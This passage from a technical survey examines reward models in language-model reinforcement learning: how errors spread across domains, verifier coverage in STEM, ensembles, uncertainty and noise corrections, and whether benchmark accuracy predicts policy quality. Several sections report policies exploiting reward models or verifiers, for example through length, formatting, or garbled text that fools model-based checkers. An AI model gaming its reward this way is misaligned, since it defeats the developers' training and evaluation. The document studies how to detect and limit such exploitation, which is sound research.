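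A shared KL penalty doesn't ensure that the policy moves equally far in both domains. If the scores on a prompt follow a normal distribution, the optimal penalised policy moves a distance proportional to their standard deviation. A reward model that spreads its scores twice as widely on physics as on chat therefore moves the policy twice as far on physics, even if the extra spread is all error.

The KL divergence that developers usually monitor is also an average over prompts. In the example, an average of about 11.1 nats could mean that both domains are at *d* = 3.3, or that one is at 2.5 and the other at 4. In the second case, for the same monitored divergence, the average gain is 1.83 if the weaker domain is at 2.5 and 1.34 if it is at 4.

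## Training one policy on several domains at once

A policy uses the same weights for every subject, so an update that reinforces a physics answer also changes, at least slightly, how it answers everything else. An unreliable reward in one domain can therefore affect domains where the reward model never scored an answer.

### How an error travels between domains

Suppose training reinforces an answer *y* to a prompt *x* with advantage *A*. The log-probability of another answer *y*′ to another prompt *x*′ then changes by approximately

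$$\eta\,A\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x')\cdot\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

where η is the learning rate. If the two answers are the same, the dot product is a squared length, which can't be negative, so the sign of the advantage decides the direction. For answers to different prompts, the dot product can be positive, negative or close to zero. It is large when the two answers depend on the weights in similar ways. Headings, long summaries and a confident tone can appear in any subject, but the value of a particular integral can't. Errors about presentation therefore probably spread further than errors about facts.

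When a policy learns one habit across several domains, a small domain with a strong reward bias can determine whether the habit becomes more or less common. Suppose three quarters of the prompts are chat and one quarter physics, and the reward model penalises headings with a strength of 0.1 on chat but rewards them with a strength of 0.5 on physics. If the policy learns a single tendency to use headings, the combined push is 0.75 × (−0.1) + 0.25 × 0.5 = +0.05, and headings become more common in both domains. A large policy can learn to behave differently in each domain, which weakens the effect but may not remove it.

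How the loss is averaged across a batch also matters. Standard GRPO averages the loss within each answer first, so every answer counts equally. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) note in *Nemotron-Cascade*, a report on NVIDIA models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, that recipes for long reasoning usually average over all the tokens in the batch instead. A 6,000-token derivation then has 12 times the weight of a 500-token chat reply. If the reward model is weaker on derivations, its least reliable scores get the most weight in the update.

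There are also reasons to expect limited interference between domains. Wang, Lee and colleagues point out that the policy generates its own training answers, so old behaviour that still earns reward keeps appearing and being reinforced. They expect interference mainly when two domains have similar prompts but conflicting rewards, since prompts from different domains are usually distinct and most rewards favour the same broad qualities. These arguments concern a new reward overwriting behaviour learned from a sound one. They are less reassuring when a reward is faulty, because wrong answers that earn reward also keep appearing and being reinforced.

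The team's own training produced such a conflict. IFEval tests whether a model obeys instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. After preference training, the 8-billion-parameter reasoning model's score fell from 66.3% to 45.5%. The team attributes the drop to the similarity between its training prompts and IFEval's, together with a reward model that scored responses highly for qualities people like even when those responses broke the instruction. This explanation is consistent with RewardBench 2, where most reward models did poorly on precise instruction following.

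### Comparisons within a prompt and across prompts

If a reward model scores every chemistry answer three points too high, the error cancels in GRPO, RLOO and best-of-*n*, which compare answers only within a prompt. It doesn't cancel when a developer scores answers to many prompts, keeps the top 30% overall and fine-tunes the policy on them. Chemistry answers would then crowd out answers from other subjects, even if the reward model correctly ranked every pair of answers to the same prompt.

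*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) measured how well reward models make this kind of selection. Its main test pooled four answers to each of 378 prompts from HelpSteer, an earlier NVIDIA dataset in which people rated the helpfulness of answers from 0 to 4. Six open reward models each selected 30% of the pool. Their selections averaged between 3.20 and 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection and 3.73 for the best possible one.

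They then tried to remove the score differences between prompts. For each prompt, they generated 12 separate reference answers and subtracted the references' average score from every candidate's score. This left the ranking within each prompt unchanged but replaced 23 to 50% of the selected answers. The average rating of the selection fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points, because the score differences between prompts were informative: some prompts had better answers than others.

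Most of the possible improvement was also in the comparison between prompts. Keeping a different number of answers from each prompt, without changing any ranking, could have raised the average rating by 0.36 to 0.48 points. Correcting the rankings as well would have added only 0.035 to 0.055 points.

Pairwise accuracy does not measure this ability. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained 1.7-billion-parameter reward models with and without a term that matches the average score on a prompt to the average human rating. The version without the term had slightly higher pairwise accuracy (76.1% against 75.3%) but selected answers rated 0.118 points lower. The experiments tested data selection but did not test policies trained on the selected data or compare subject areas. Still, they imply that a reward model suitable for GRPO may be a poor filter for a mixed dataset. Selecting the best answers to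 each prompt, or setting a quota for each domain, avoids relying on scores that were not trained to be comparable.

### Leaving maths out of preference training

A developer who distrusts the reward model in one domain can avoid using it to score that domain's prompts. Wang, Lee and colleagues did this by training in successive stages, each with its own reward. They began with preference training, followed by stages for checkable instructions, maths, competitive programming and software repair.

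Their reward model started from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and was trained on 82,000 preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss. About 36,000 pairs came from HelpSteer3, after the team dropped the ties, and 10,000 from its predecessor, HelpSteer2. The team also made pairs by rewriting a prompt so that it was slightly off topic. They labeled a stronger language model's answer to the altered prompt as rejected and a weaker model's answer to the original as preferred. Such pairs train the reward model to give irrelevant answers lower scores. The team also asked strong models for subtly wrong answers, which might have trained it to penalize errors, but this attempt failed.

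Preference training used GRPO for about 800 steps, with eight answers per prompt and no KL penalty. The reward model scored only the final answer, not the reasoning before it. If the policy reached the length limit before finishing its reasoning, the reward model scored the unfinished text, usually low.

The team drew the prompts from the reward model's own preference data, because unfamiliar prompts often made training unstable or caused it to collapse. It removed maths and competitive programming prompts because answer checkers and test suites would give more reliable rewards for them in the later stages. In early experiments, keeping the maths prompts lowered performance on AIME 2025 by 2%.

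This is direct but limited evidence that preference rewards on maths can harm maths performance. The report gives the result in one sentence, with no table and no measure of variation between runs. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so two percentage points would be less than one problem. The exclusion didn't cover all of STEM, so the result provides little evidence about explanations in physics or chemistry.

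In separate experiments, the team trained a 7-billion-parameter policy against reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, and the larger ones gave better results. With the smallest, the policy raised its score largely by writing longer answers. With the largest, answer lengths were much more stable, and accuracy on AIME 2025 ended about 3% higher. Code results differed by no more than 1% across reward models. If these runs left out maths prompts, as the final recipe did, the AIME difference must have come through the shared weights.

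The smallest reward model needed several safeguards to keep training stable. The table gives the best result before collapse for each combination. In ArenaHard, another language model grades answers to difficult user requests, and the style-controlled version corrects for length and formatting.

| Training against the 7B reward model | Step | ArenaHard | ArenaHard, style-controlled | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
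| KL penalty, loss averaged over all tokens | 350 | 46.63 | 43.05 | 52.55 |
| KL penalty, loss averaged within each answer | 550 | 48.71 | 46.60 | 53.23 |
| The same, with bounded scores | 950 | 50.78 | 45.76 | 51.20 |

The team normalised the scores within each group and bounded them with the tanh function to limit the influence of extreme values. Training then stayed stable for longer and the ordinary ArenaHard score rose, but the style-controlled score and AIME accuracy fell slightly. Some of the extra ArenaHard gain may therefore have come from presentation. With the 72-billion-parameter reward model, training did about as well without any of these safeguards.

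### Preference training that improved reasoning

The same report contains strong evidence that preference training need not harm STEM performance. The 8-billion-parameter reasoning model improved at maths, competitive programming and graduate-level science questions after a preference stage that included no maths or competitive-programming prompts.

| Benchmark | Before preference training | After |
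|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (maths) | 71.6 | 75.1 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 64.2 | 67.3 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 56.7 | 67.3 |
| ArenaHard (user requests) | 71.7 | 89.9 |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 66.3 | 45.5 |

The 14-billion-parameter model gained 9.2 points on the programming benchmark but only 0.7 on AIME 2025, where it started out stronger.

Wang, Lee and colleagues attribute the gains to shorter and less repetitive reasoning, which left more room to finish a solution within the length limit. On this account, the reward model made the policy's reasoning more concise in every subject, which let the policy make better use of the mathematics it had already learned without learning any more. A reward model can thus improve a policy's STEM performance even if it can't distinguish sound derivations from faulty ones. The gain should shrink once the policy no longer uses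 unnecessary tokens.

The next stage repaired the damage to IFEval. Rewarding the policy only for obeying the instruction lowered the quality of its answers, because a badly written summary earned full marks as long as it was under the word limit. For the reasoning models, the team therefore combined the checker with the reward model:

$$r_i=\begin{cases}1+\sigma(\hat r_i) & \text{if the answer obeys the instruction}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

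Here $\hat r_i$ is the reward model's score after normalisation within the group, and σ maps it to a number between 0 and 1. An answer that breaks the instruction can never rank above one that obeys it, however high its reward model score. IFEval rose from 45.5% to 83.3%, while ArenaHard fell from 89.9 to 86.3.

The formula would also suit a physics problem with a known result. A checker would test each answer against that result, and the reward model would rank the explanations that reach it. The team didn't use the formula this way, and its maths stage rewarded only correct final answers and penalised switching languages.

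### How DeepSeek divided the rewards

DeepSeek mixed domains within a single stage but chose the reward according to the prompt. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes rule-based rewards for maths, code and logic, and learned reward models for general prompts. The team did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen policies exploit them in large-scale training, and because retraining them would require more computation and complicate the process.

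The team trained the helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers, none of them to reasoning questions. DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model, judged each pair four times with the answers in random order. The team averaged the verdicts, kept only pairs with a clear difference and balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected answers. A separate model, trained on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe, scored safety.

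These precautions didn't prevent exploitation. A plot in the report's appendix shows the reward rising during training with the helpfulness reward model while performance on Codeforces, a competitive-programming site, falls. The team therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps.

Of the published cases compared here, the plot most clearly shows a preference reward rising while a technical skill declines. If the programming prompts in that run had rule-based rewards, as in the final recipe, the decline must have come from updates on general prompts. But the appendix doesn't give the mix of prompts, so the reward model may have scored programming answers directly. There is also no matching run without the helpfulness reward.

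NVIDIA's programming scores rose after preference training, while DeepSeek's fell during it. Several differences could explain this. NVIDIA's policy was verbose and hadn't yet had reinforcement learning, so it was easy to improve. DeepSeek's already had extensive training on reasoning, so it may have had less room to improve and been easier to make worse. Human judgements made up much of NVIDIA's preference data, while DeepSeek's labels came from a language model.

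The order of training also affects how much damage remains. NVIDIA put preference training first, so later stages with verifiers could repair technical skills. In an early study, the team had trained on maths and code before preferences. It switched the order because a policy already trained on preferences started the maths stage with higher accuracy and needed fewer steps. DeepSeek left preference training until near the end and limited the damage by keeping it short.

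### How much of STEM a verifier can cover

Replacing the reward model with a verifier works best in maths. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three widely used rule-based checkers on answers from a strong reasoning model. Answers the checkers accepted were correct more than 99% of the time, but on one difficult maths dataset the checkers recognised only 78% of the correct answers. They can reject an equivalent answer written in a different form, such as 90° when the reference is 0.5π, or 180 minutes when it is 3 hours. Recall, the share of correct answers a checker accepts, also tended to fall as the policy got stronger, because stronger policies solved problems with more complicated answers.

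Science is much harder to check by rule. Gupta and Joshi put the checkers' recall on general science at 0.35 to 0.58. Because there are so few false positives, *J* is close to the recall, so learning should still go in the right direction. But the checkers give much less signal on hard questions. Suppose a policy answers a question correctly one time in ten and writes answers in groups of eight. A perfect checker would pass at least one answer in 57% of groups. A checker with a recall of 0.47 would do so in 32%, if its errors are independent between answers. Groups in which no answer passes produce no update, so maths prompts have a disproportionate influence on the shared weights in a mixed run.

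A language model can compare answers more flexibly than a rule-based checker. *General-Reasoner* (2025) reports that, of 50,000 pairs of answers that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash labeled correct, a rule-based checker accepted 22.2% and a trained model accepted 78.7%. The gap was largest in fields such as physics and engineering, where answers take many forms. These figures treat Gemini's labels as correct, so they measure agreement with Gemini more than accuracy.

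A verifier may not need special training to judge answers accurately. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compared 13 model-based verifiers. Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, agreed with the correct verdicts 92.26% of the time, while verifiers trained for the task stayed below 90%, mainly because they rejected too many correct answers. With only 168 answers in the comparison, a difference of a few points could be chance.

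Huang, Zeng and colleagues combined the two approaches by asking a language model to judge only the answers that the rules had rejected. Qwen2.5-7B trained this way averaged 57.3% on six maths benchmarks, compared with 55.0% when trained on the rules alone, but training took 25.7% longer. On general science, where the rules recognised only 47% of correct answers, the advantage grew to 3.6 points. The improvement is modest compared with the number of correct answers the rules had missed.

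The language model also brings back the risk of exploitation. The team fine-tuned a small verifier, which raised its recall from 0.49 to 0.62 on answers that the rules had missed and also improved its precision. But the policy trained with this verifier as its reward averaged only 55.6%, because it learned to write patterns that the verifier wrongly accepted. Even empty characters or garbled text could fool verifiers that write out their reasoning. A verifier that gives its verdict directly was more robust, and the team saw no exploitation in the run that used it.

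All these verifiers need a reference answer. NVIDIA's maths stage left out proofs, questions with several parts and multiple-choice questions, because a rule-based checker can't verify them or the policy can guess the answer. DeepSeek's fine-tuning data, which drew on answers that rules or a model had checked against a reference, included 395,285 maths examples and only 10,124 from other STEM subjects. Gupta and Joshi describe newer methods that use no checker and reward the policy for giving the reference answer a high probability, but these methods still need the reference.

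Open-ended explanations, such as why a buffer solution resists changes in pH, have no reference answer. A developer can use a language model to grade them against written criteria, but that model is another learned judge and makes its own errors. For this part of STEM, developers often have to use a learned reward and decide how much to trust it.

### Ensembles

The oldest of the methods for limiting that trust trains several reward models and compares their scores. If they disagree about an answer, at least one must be wrong. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace the approach to work by Coste and colleagues, who tested two cautious ways of combining the scores. Worst-case optimisation uses the lowest score. Uncertainty-weighted optimisation uses the average minus a penalty for disagreement:

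$$r = \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_m)-\lambda\,\mathrm{var}(r_1,\dots,r_m)$$

Suppose three reward models give an ordinary answer 2 points each and a strange one 6, 1 and 2. The strange answer has a higher average, 3 rather than 2, but its variance is 4.67. With λ = 0.5, its combined score is 3 − 0.5 × 4.67 ≈ 0.67, while the ordinary answer, which has no variance, keeps its score of 2.

Suppose a long, wrong derivation receives 3 points from all three models because they all learned from the same data to favour length. The variance is zero, so the derivation keeps its score and ranks first. Eisenstein and colleagues found that, in practice, policies still exploited superficial features when every model in the ensemble rewarded them.

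Coste and colleagues found that ensembles reduced overoptimisation in a gold-model setup like that of Gao and colleagues. The reward models' errors in that setup came from training on a limited number of comparisons. More recently, Ono and colleagues tested an ensemble of three reward models as a baseline for their own method. The ensemble helped with general instruction following but did worse than ordinary training on summarisation. The researchers used smaller reward models in the ensemble to keep the total size comparable, which may partly explain the worse result.

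### Doubtful advantage signs

Ono and colleagues' method needs only one reward model. It looks for advantages whose sign a small change to the reward model would reverse.

The reward model's last layer multiplies an answer's internal features *h* by a set of weights to get a score. Let *h̄* be the average features of the answers in the group. The smallest change to those weights that can reverse the sign of the advantage *A* has size

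$$\Delta=\frac{|A|}{\lVert h-\bar h\rVert}$$

An advantage is easy to reverse if it is small or if the answer's features differ a lot from the others'. The method multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε is a threshold. Suppose two answers both have an advantage of 1, and their features are at distances 2 and 10 from the average. Their Δ values are 0.5 and 0.1. With ε = 0.2, the first answer's advantage shrinks to 0.6, while the second's becomes −1, so training makes the second answer less likely.

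The team tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts and on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. The reward models learned from comparisons labelled by a stronger reward model or by GPT-4.1 Nano, which then judged the trained policies. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the policy's answer beat a human-written one.

| Policy and task | Before training | Ordinary training | Ensemble | Sign method |
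|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 15.7 | 21.0 | 6.1 | 60.0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, summaries | 27.3 | 66.9 | 59.6 | 66.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 25.2 | 63.6 | 38.1 | 72.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, summaries | 35.6 | 89.9 | 81.8 | 91.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, instructions | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, instructions | 47.9 | 42.3 | 46.9 | 50.8 |

The method gained 39 points over ordinary training in the best case and nothing in the worst. It helped most when the reward model was small or had little preference data. It still needed the KL penalty, since quality collapsed when that penalty was very weak. The team chose the settings of every method using the judge's verdicts, which a developer wouldn't have in practice.

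None of these tests involved STEM or several domains. The method computes ε from all the answers in a batch, which would be useful when the batch mixes domains. If Δ were typically smaller on physics than on chat, physics answers would lose more of their influence without anyone labelling the domains. But Δ measures how easily an advantage's sign would change, not whether the sign is correct. A reward model that strongly prefers long derivations could give a long but wrong derivation a large advantage and a large Δ.

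### Uncertainty in each score

A reward model can also estimate its own uncertainty. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) have it predict a range of likely ratings for each answer instead of a single number. They use held-out ratings to adjust the ranges so that these contain the true rating about as often as intended, for example 90% of the time. They then use the middle of the predicted distribution as the answer's score and the width of the range to set a noise variance $n_i^2$ for that answer.

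During GRPO, they subtract the average noise variance in the group from the variance of the scores. What remains, $s^2$, estimates how much the answers really differ. The advantage becomes

$$A_i=\frac{s^2}{s^2+n_i^2}\cdot\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}$$

An answer with a very uncertain score gets a small advantage, even if the score is extreme. The formula also restores some of the information that GRPO loses when it divides by the standard deviation. Suppose the scores on a chat prompt and a physics prompt both have a variance of 4. The noise variance is 1 for every chat answer and 3 for every physics answer. The chat advantages are then 87% as large as they would be in ordinary GRPO, and the physics advantages are 50% as large. If noise accounts for all the variation, the update almost disappears.

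Pan and colleagues have so far tested only the uncertainty estimates. They predicted ratings on three datasets and checked the predictions for the half of the answers with the lowest estimated uncertainty. On HelpSteer, the predictions explained 54.3% of the variance in the ratings for this half, compared with 52.7% for the best competing method and 35.7% for a random half. They claim in the abstract that the method reduces exploitation, but they did not train a policy in their experiments and leave such tests to future work. The adjustment also relies on held-out data resembling the training data, so the ranges could be too narrow on an unfamiliar subject or after the policy has changed.

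### Correcting for a known error rate

If a developer knows how often the reward is wrong, they can correct the updates. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, treat the reward as a pass or fail that sometimes flips at random. The average observed reward is then FPR for a wrong answer and FPR + *J* for a correct one. Subtracting FPR and dividing by *J* recovers the true reward on average. GRPO's normalisation would cancel this correction, so they apply it after normalising.

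They first tested the correction in maths and code on rewards flipped at random at known rates. It recovered the lost performance and sometimes exceeded training without noise. They then applied a pass mark to the scores of existing reward models and estimated the error rates from data with known answers. Correcting for those errors improved accuracy by up to 6.7 percentage points in maths and 1.5 in code over the same reward models without correction. Part of that gain may depend on the training setup. Gupta and Joshi note that the experiments left out GRPO's usual limit on the size of each update, and that restoring it raised the uncorrected result by about 6 points in a short test.

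Another correction suits false rejections, which are common in science. Gupta and Joshi describe work by Cai and colleagues, who sent about 10% of the answers that a rule-based checker rejected to a small language model to estimate how often the checker was wrong. When the checker rejected correct answers because of their format, the correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. It failed when wrong reference answers matched the policy's own mistakes, even when it used the true error rates. No published work tests either correction against errors that the policy can learn to cause.

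In a mixed run with a *J* of 0.7 on chat and 0.3 on physics, correcting for error rates multiplies chat updates by 1.4 and physics updates by 3.3, so that the policy learns both domains at the same average rate. Weighting by uncertainty would instead make the physics updates smaller. Larger updates make sense if the physics errors are random, though they also increase the noise. If the reward model consistently favours fluent but wrong derivations, the correction would teach the policy that mistake faster.

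## Whether measured accuracy predicts the trained policy

Developers usually choose a reward model by its benchmark accuracy, because training a policy against every candidate would cost too much. This works only if more accurate reward models tend to produce better policies. Several teams have tested this by comparing policies trained against reward models of known accuracy.

### Three policies from the HelpSteer3 study

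Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with RLOO against three reward models: their English model, their multilingual model, and a baseline, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, which NVIDIA had trained earlier on HelpSteer2 data. Language models then graded the policies on three benchmarks. MT-Bench has 80 two-part questions graded out of 10, ArenaHard has 500 difficult requests, and WildBench has 1,024 real-user tasks in five categories.

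| | Before training | English | Multilingual | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Reward model's accuracy* | | | | |
| RM-Bench | | 79.9 | 82.4 | 70.7 |
| JudgeBench | | 73.7 | 69.4 | 66.9 |
| *Policy's score* | | | | |
| ArenaHard | 62.4 | 87.0 | 69.8 | 80.7 |
| MT-Bench | 8.29 | 9.24 | 8.81 | 9.04 |
| WildBench overall | 52.5 | 60.0 | 55.5 | 58.9 |
| WildBench creative | 55.5 | 65.0 | 58.7 | 63.6 |
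| WildBench planning and reasoning | 54.1 | 60.8 | 56.9 | 60.9 |
| WildBench data analysis and maths | 48.2 | 52.5 | 50.8 | 53.4 |
| WildBench information and advice | 54.8 | 62.2 | 58.4 | 61.9 |
| WildBench coding | 51.7 | 62.0 | 54.7 | 57.6 |

The multilingual reward model was the most accurate on RM-Bench, but the policy trained against it scored lowest of the three on every benchmark and in every WildBench category. The baseline was 11.7 points less accurate on RM-Bench, yet its policy scored 10.9 points higher on ArenaHard. The English model scored highest on JudgeBench and had the best policy, but the multilingual model also scored above the baseline on JudgeBench despite having a worse policy.

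Accuracy by subject predicted the policy's gains no better. On RM-Bench, the English model was much more accurate in maths (84.5%) than in code (69.3%). On WildBench, however, its policy improved most in coding, by 10.3 points, and least in data analysis and maths, by 4.3. The baseline model scored 64.3% on RM-Bench maths, yet its policy gained 5.2 points in data analysis and maths. The 0.9-point difference between the two policies may be noise, but the English model's 20-point lead in maths accuracy brought no visible advantage. The benchmarks' categories don't match exactly, since analysing a user's data is a different task from solving a set problem. Wang and colleagues suggest that HelpSteer3 contains too few tasks of this kind.

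One serious confound in the comparison is that each policy trained on prompts from its own reward model's dataset. The multilingual policy therefore trained on requests in Chinese, Korean, French and other languages but was tested mostly in English, which alone might explain its small gains.

The graders may also share some of the reward models' bias towards long, formatted answers. Length and formatting influenced the English reward model more than the multilingual one, and the baseline most of all. The baseline scored 92.2% on RM-Bench's easy pairs but only 48.0% on the hard ones, where the worse answer has the better presentation. The two reward models more affected by presentation produced the two policies that the graders preferred. If the graders do share this bias, the multilingual model's lower sensitivity to style would have counted against its policy. The results table has no style-controlled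 scores to test this.

### Accuracy against a simulated true reward

A cleaner test changes only the reward model. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the same preference data, flipping a different share of the labels for each. They treated each one in turn as the gold reward model and the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they measured the proxy's accuracy on RewardBench and trained policies against both models with the same settings. They then calculated how much of the possible improvement the proxy delivered:

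$$\frac{J(\pi)-J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_0)}$$

Here *J* is a policy's average gold score, π₀ is the starting policy, π is the policy trained against the proxy, and π\* is the policy trained against the gold model. If training against the gold model raises *J* by 2 points and training against the proxy raises it by 1.5, the ratio is 0.75.

The rank correlation between accuracy and this ratio was 0.75 for best-of-*n* and 0.61 for PPO without a KL penalty. Choosing the most accurate proxy helped but did not reliably produce the best policy. The resulting policy's average reciprocal rank was 0.63 for best-of-*n* and 0.52 for PPO, where always ranking first would score 1 and always ranking second would score 0.5.

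A reward model's accuracy best predicted the outcome of best-of-*n* when the test pairs set a middling answer against a poor one, and the outcome of PPO when they set a very good answer against a middling one. Wen and colleagues attribute the difference to PPO's stronger optimisation, which moves the policy further towards highly ranked answers, so the reward model has to tell good answers from better ones. A benchmark that pairs sound answers with obviously flawed ones may not measure this ability.

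Proxies with similar accuracy also led to different amounts of overoptimisation. When the gold model was trained on clean labels, its score hardly fell as best-of-*n* drew more samples. When the gold model was trained with 15% of its labels flipped, its score fell under almost every proxy, including proxies about as accurate as those in the first case.

These correlations may be higher than a developer would see in practice. Random label flips mainly vary the amount of noise, while public reward models also differ in their training data, base models and biases.

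### Votes from people

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, replaced the simulated reward with human votes. Nine public reward models each scored 16 answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts. The top-scoring answer became the preferred one in a training pair, and a randomly chosen lower-ranked answer became the rejected one. The researchers then trained nine copies of the policy, one per reward model, with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from such pairs without reinforcement learning. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models, cast 12,190 votes on the trained models' answers.

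The best policy scored 1216 and the worst 1172, which means the best would win about 56% of direct comparisons with the worst. The original model scored 1178, and four of the nine reward models, all popular and highly ranked, produced policies that were no better.

Pairwise accuracy on a separate set of 16,038 human comparisons was the best predictor of these scores, with a correlation of 0.77. A reward model's ability to rank 20 chatbots correctly overall was almost useless for predicting them. An overall ranking averages over thousands of answers, which cancels errors that training on individual pairs does not. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, a summary of the same study, reports that on difficult prompts, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B's ranking of the chatbots had a correlation of 0.95 with people's, the highest of any reward model. But it agreed with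 people on only 56.6% of individual pairs, the lowest figure in the table, and the policy trained against it was among the four that didn't improve.

Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the votes, partly because Frick and colleagues chose reward models that scored high on that benchmark. The comparison therefore shows little about the difference between good and bad reward models.

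The correlation of 0.77 is also uncertain. With nine reward models, its 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95, and the team compared dozens of combinations of metric and subject, so the highest correlation is probably partly due to luck. DPO also tests a reward model less severely than PPO in one respect, because the reward model labels the starting policy's answers once and never scores what the policy writes later. Frick and colleagues warn that PPO may require different qualities in a reward model.

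### Good for selection, less so for PPO

Malik and colleagues tested best-of-*n* and PPO with the same benchmark, RewardBench 2, and the same starting policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. For best-of-*n*, they had 113 reward models each pick one of 16 answers to each question from seven benchmarks in maths, code, reasoning, factual recall and instruction following. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the average quality of its picks was 0.87. Scores in the maths domain predicted results in maths and code especially well.

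With PPO, by contrast, higher benchmark accuracy did not always produce a better policy. The team trained policies against 17 reward models and averaged each policy's results over nine benchmarks. The starting policy scored 54.1, and a version trained with DPO on the same preference data scored 60.3. Reward models at the low end of RewardBench 2 produced worse policies, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5, a range of almost 19 points, produced policies about as good as the DPO version. The team reported each run's best checkpoint, which would hide any decline later in training, so less accurate reward models might still have caused overoptimisation sooner.

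Some of the highest-scoring reward models did badly in PPO. They started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, while the policy came from the Tulu series, and this mismatch hurt results even though both descend from the same base model. Changing the strength of the KL penalty didn't close the performance gap between lineages. Results also dropped when the reward model and the policy were trained on different sets of prompts. Other accuracy benchmarks also predicted best-of-*n* results well and PPO results poorly.

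Neither problem explains the multilingual policy's poor results in the HelpSteer3 study. The policy and its reward model both started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and the policy trained on the reward model's prompts.

### Accurate rankings that teach slowly

Accuracy leaves out how far apart the scores are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* analyses this through reward variance, the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to the policy's answers to one prompt:

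$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

If the policy's usual answers to a question score 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502, in the correct order, the reward model's accuracy on them is 100%. But every advantage is close to zero, so a policy-gradient update hardly changes anything. The paper proves that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

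$$\Big(\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_0}[r(x,y)]\Big)^{-1/3}$$

The bound applies to the true reward as well as the proxy. The proof rules out a slow start that soon gives way to fast progress by showing that when the variance is low, the higher derivatives of the objective are small too, so the gradient can't grow quickly. If all the scores shrink to a hundredth of their size, the variance falls by a factor of 10,000 and the bound rises about 22-fold. The real slowdown is larger, since without a KL penalty each update also shrinks to a hundredth of its size.

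A perfectly accurate reward model can take arbitrarily long to improve the policy, while a very inaccurate one can improve it quickly. The inaccurate model in the proof scores one excellent answer far above the rest and gets nearly all other comparisons wrong. If the policy already writes the excellent answer often enough, it moves to that answer and the model's other mistakes stop mattering. The result assumes exact gradients and a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each answer.

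To test the theory, the team trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, with RLOO. A strong public reward model, ArmoRM, served as the true reward. The team trained five proxies on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers already in the UltraFeedback dataset. A sixth proxy ranked answers in the same order as ArmoRM but gave them scores that were closer together.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
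|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of training pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect rankings, low variance | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward (ArmoRM) | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate reward model with low reward variance improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate ones. In the first two passes through the data, training against one proxy raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward. After one pass, the increase in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on the dataset's answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94.

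The negative correlation shouldn't be taken as a general rule, because it comes from only six reward models, one of them built specifically to be accurate and slow. Low variance also mainly slows training. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the proxies and could start to fall. The more accurate reward models tended to reach a given true reward with less KL divergence. GRPO should suffer less from low variance than RLOO, because it rescales the scores within each group.

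Reward variance also depends on the policy. In experiments that trained several Pythia and Llama policies against four public reward models, the best reward model differed from one policy to another. A single leaderboard therefore can't rank reward models correctly for every developer. The same problem arises across subjects, because a policy trained with RLOO improves slowly wherever the reward model's scores lie close together, even if the rankings are correct.

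### Ignoring harmless errors

Shang and colleagues tried to improve accuracy as a predictor by not counting errors that should do little harm. Their harm-aware version of accuracy also counts a success if every worse answer scores below the policy's average score $\bar V$ on that prompt:

$$\max_k r(y_k^-) < \max\{\,r(y^+),\ \bar V\,\}$$

Here $y^+$ is the better answer and the $y_k^-$ are the worse ones. Suppose the policy's average score is 2, the better answer scores 0.5 and the worse one scores 1. The ranking is wrong, but the worse answer still scores below average, so training will usually make it less likely, and the new measure doesn't count the error. Another variant gives less weight to answers that the policy rarely writes.

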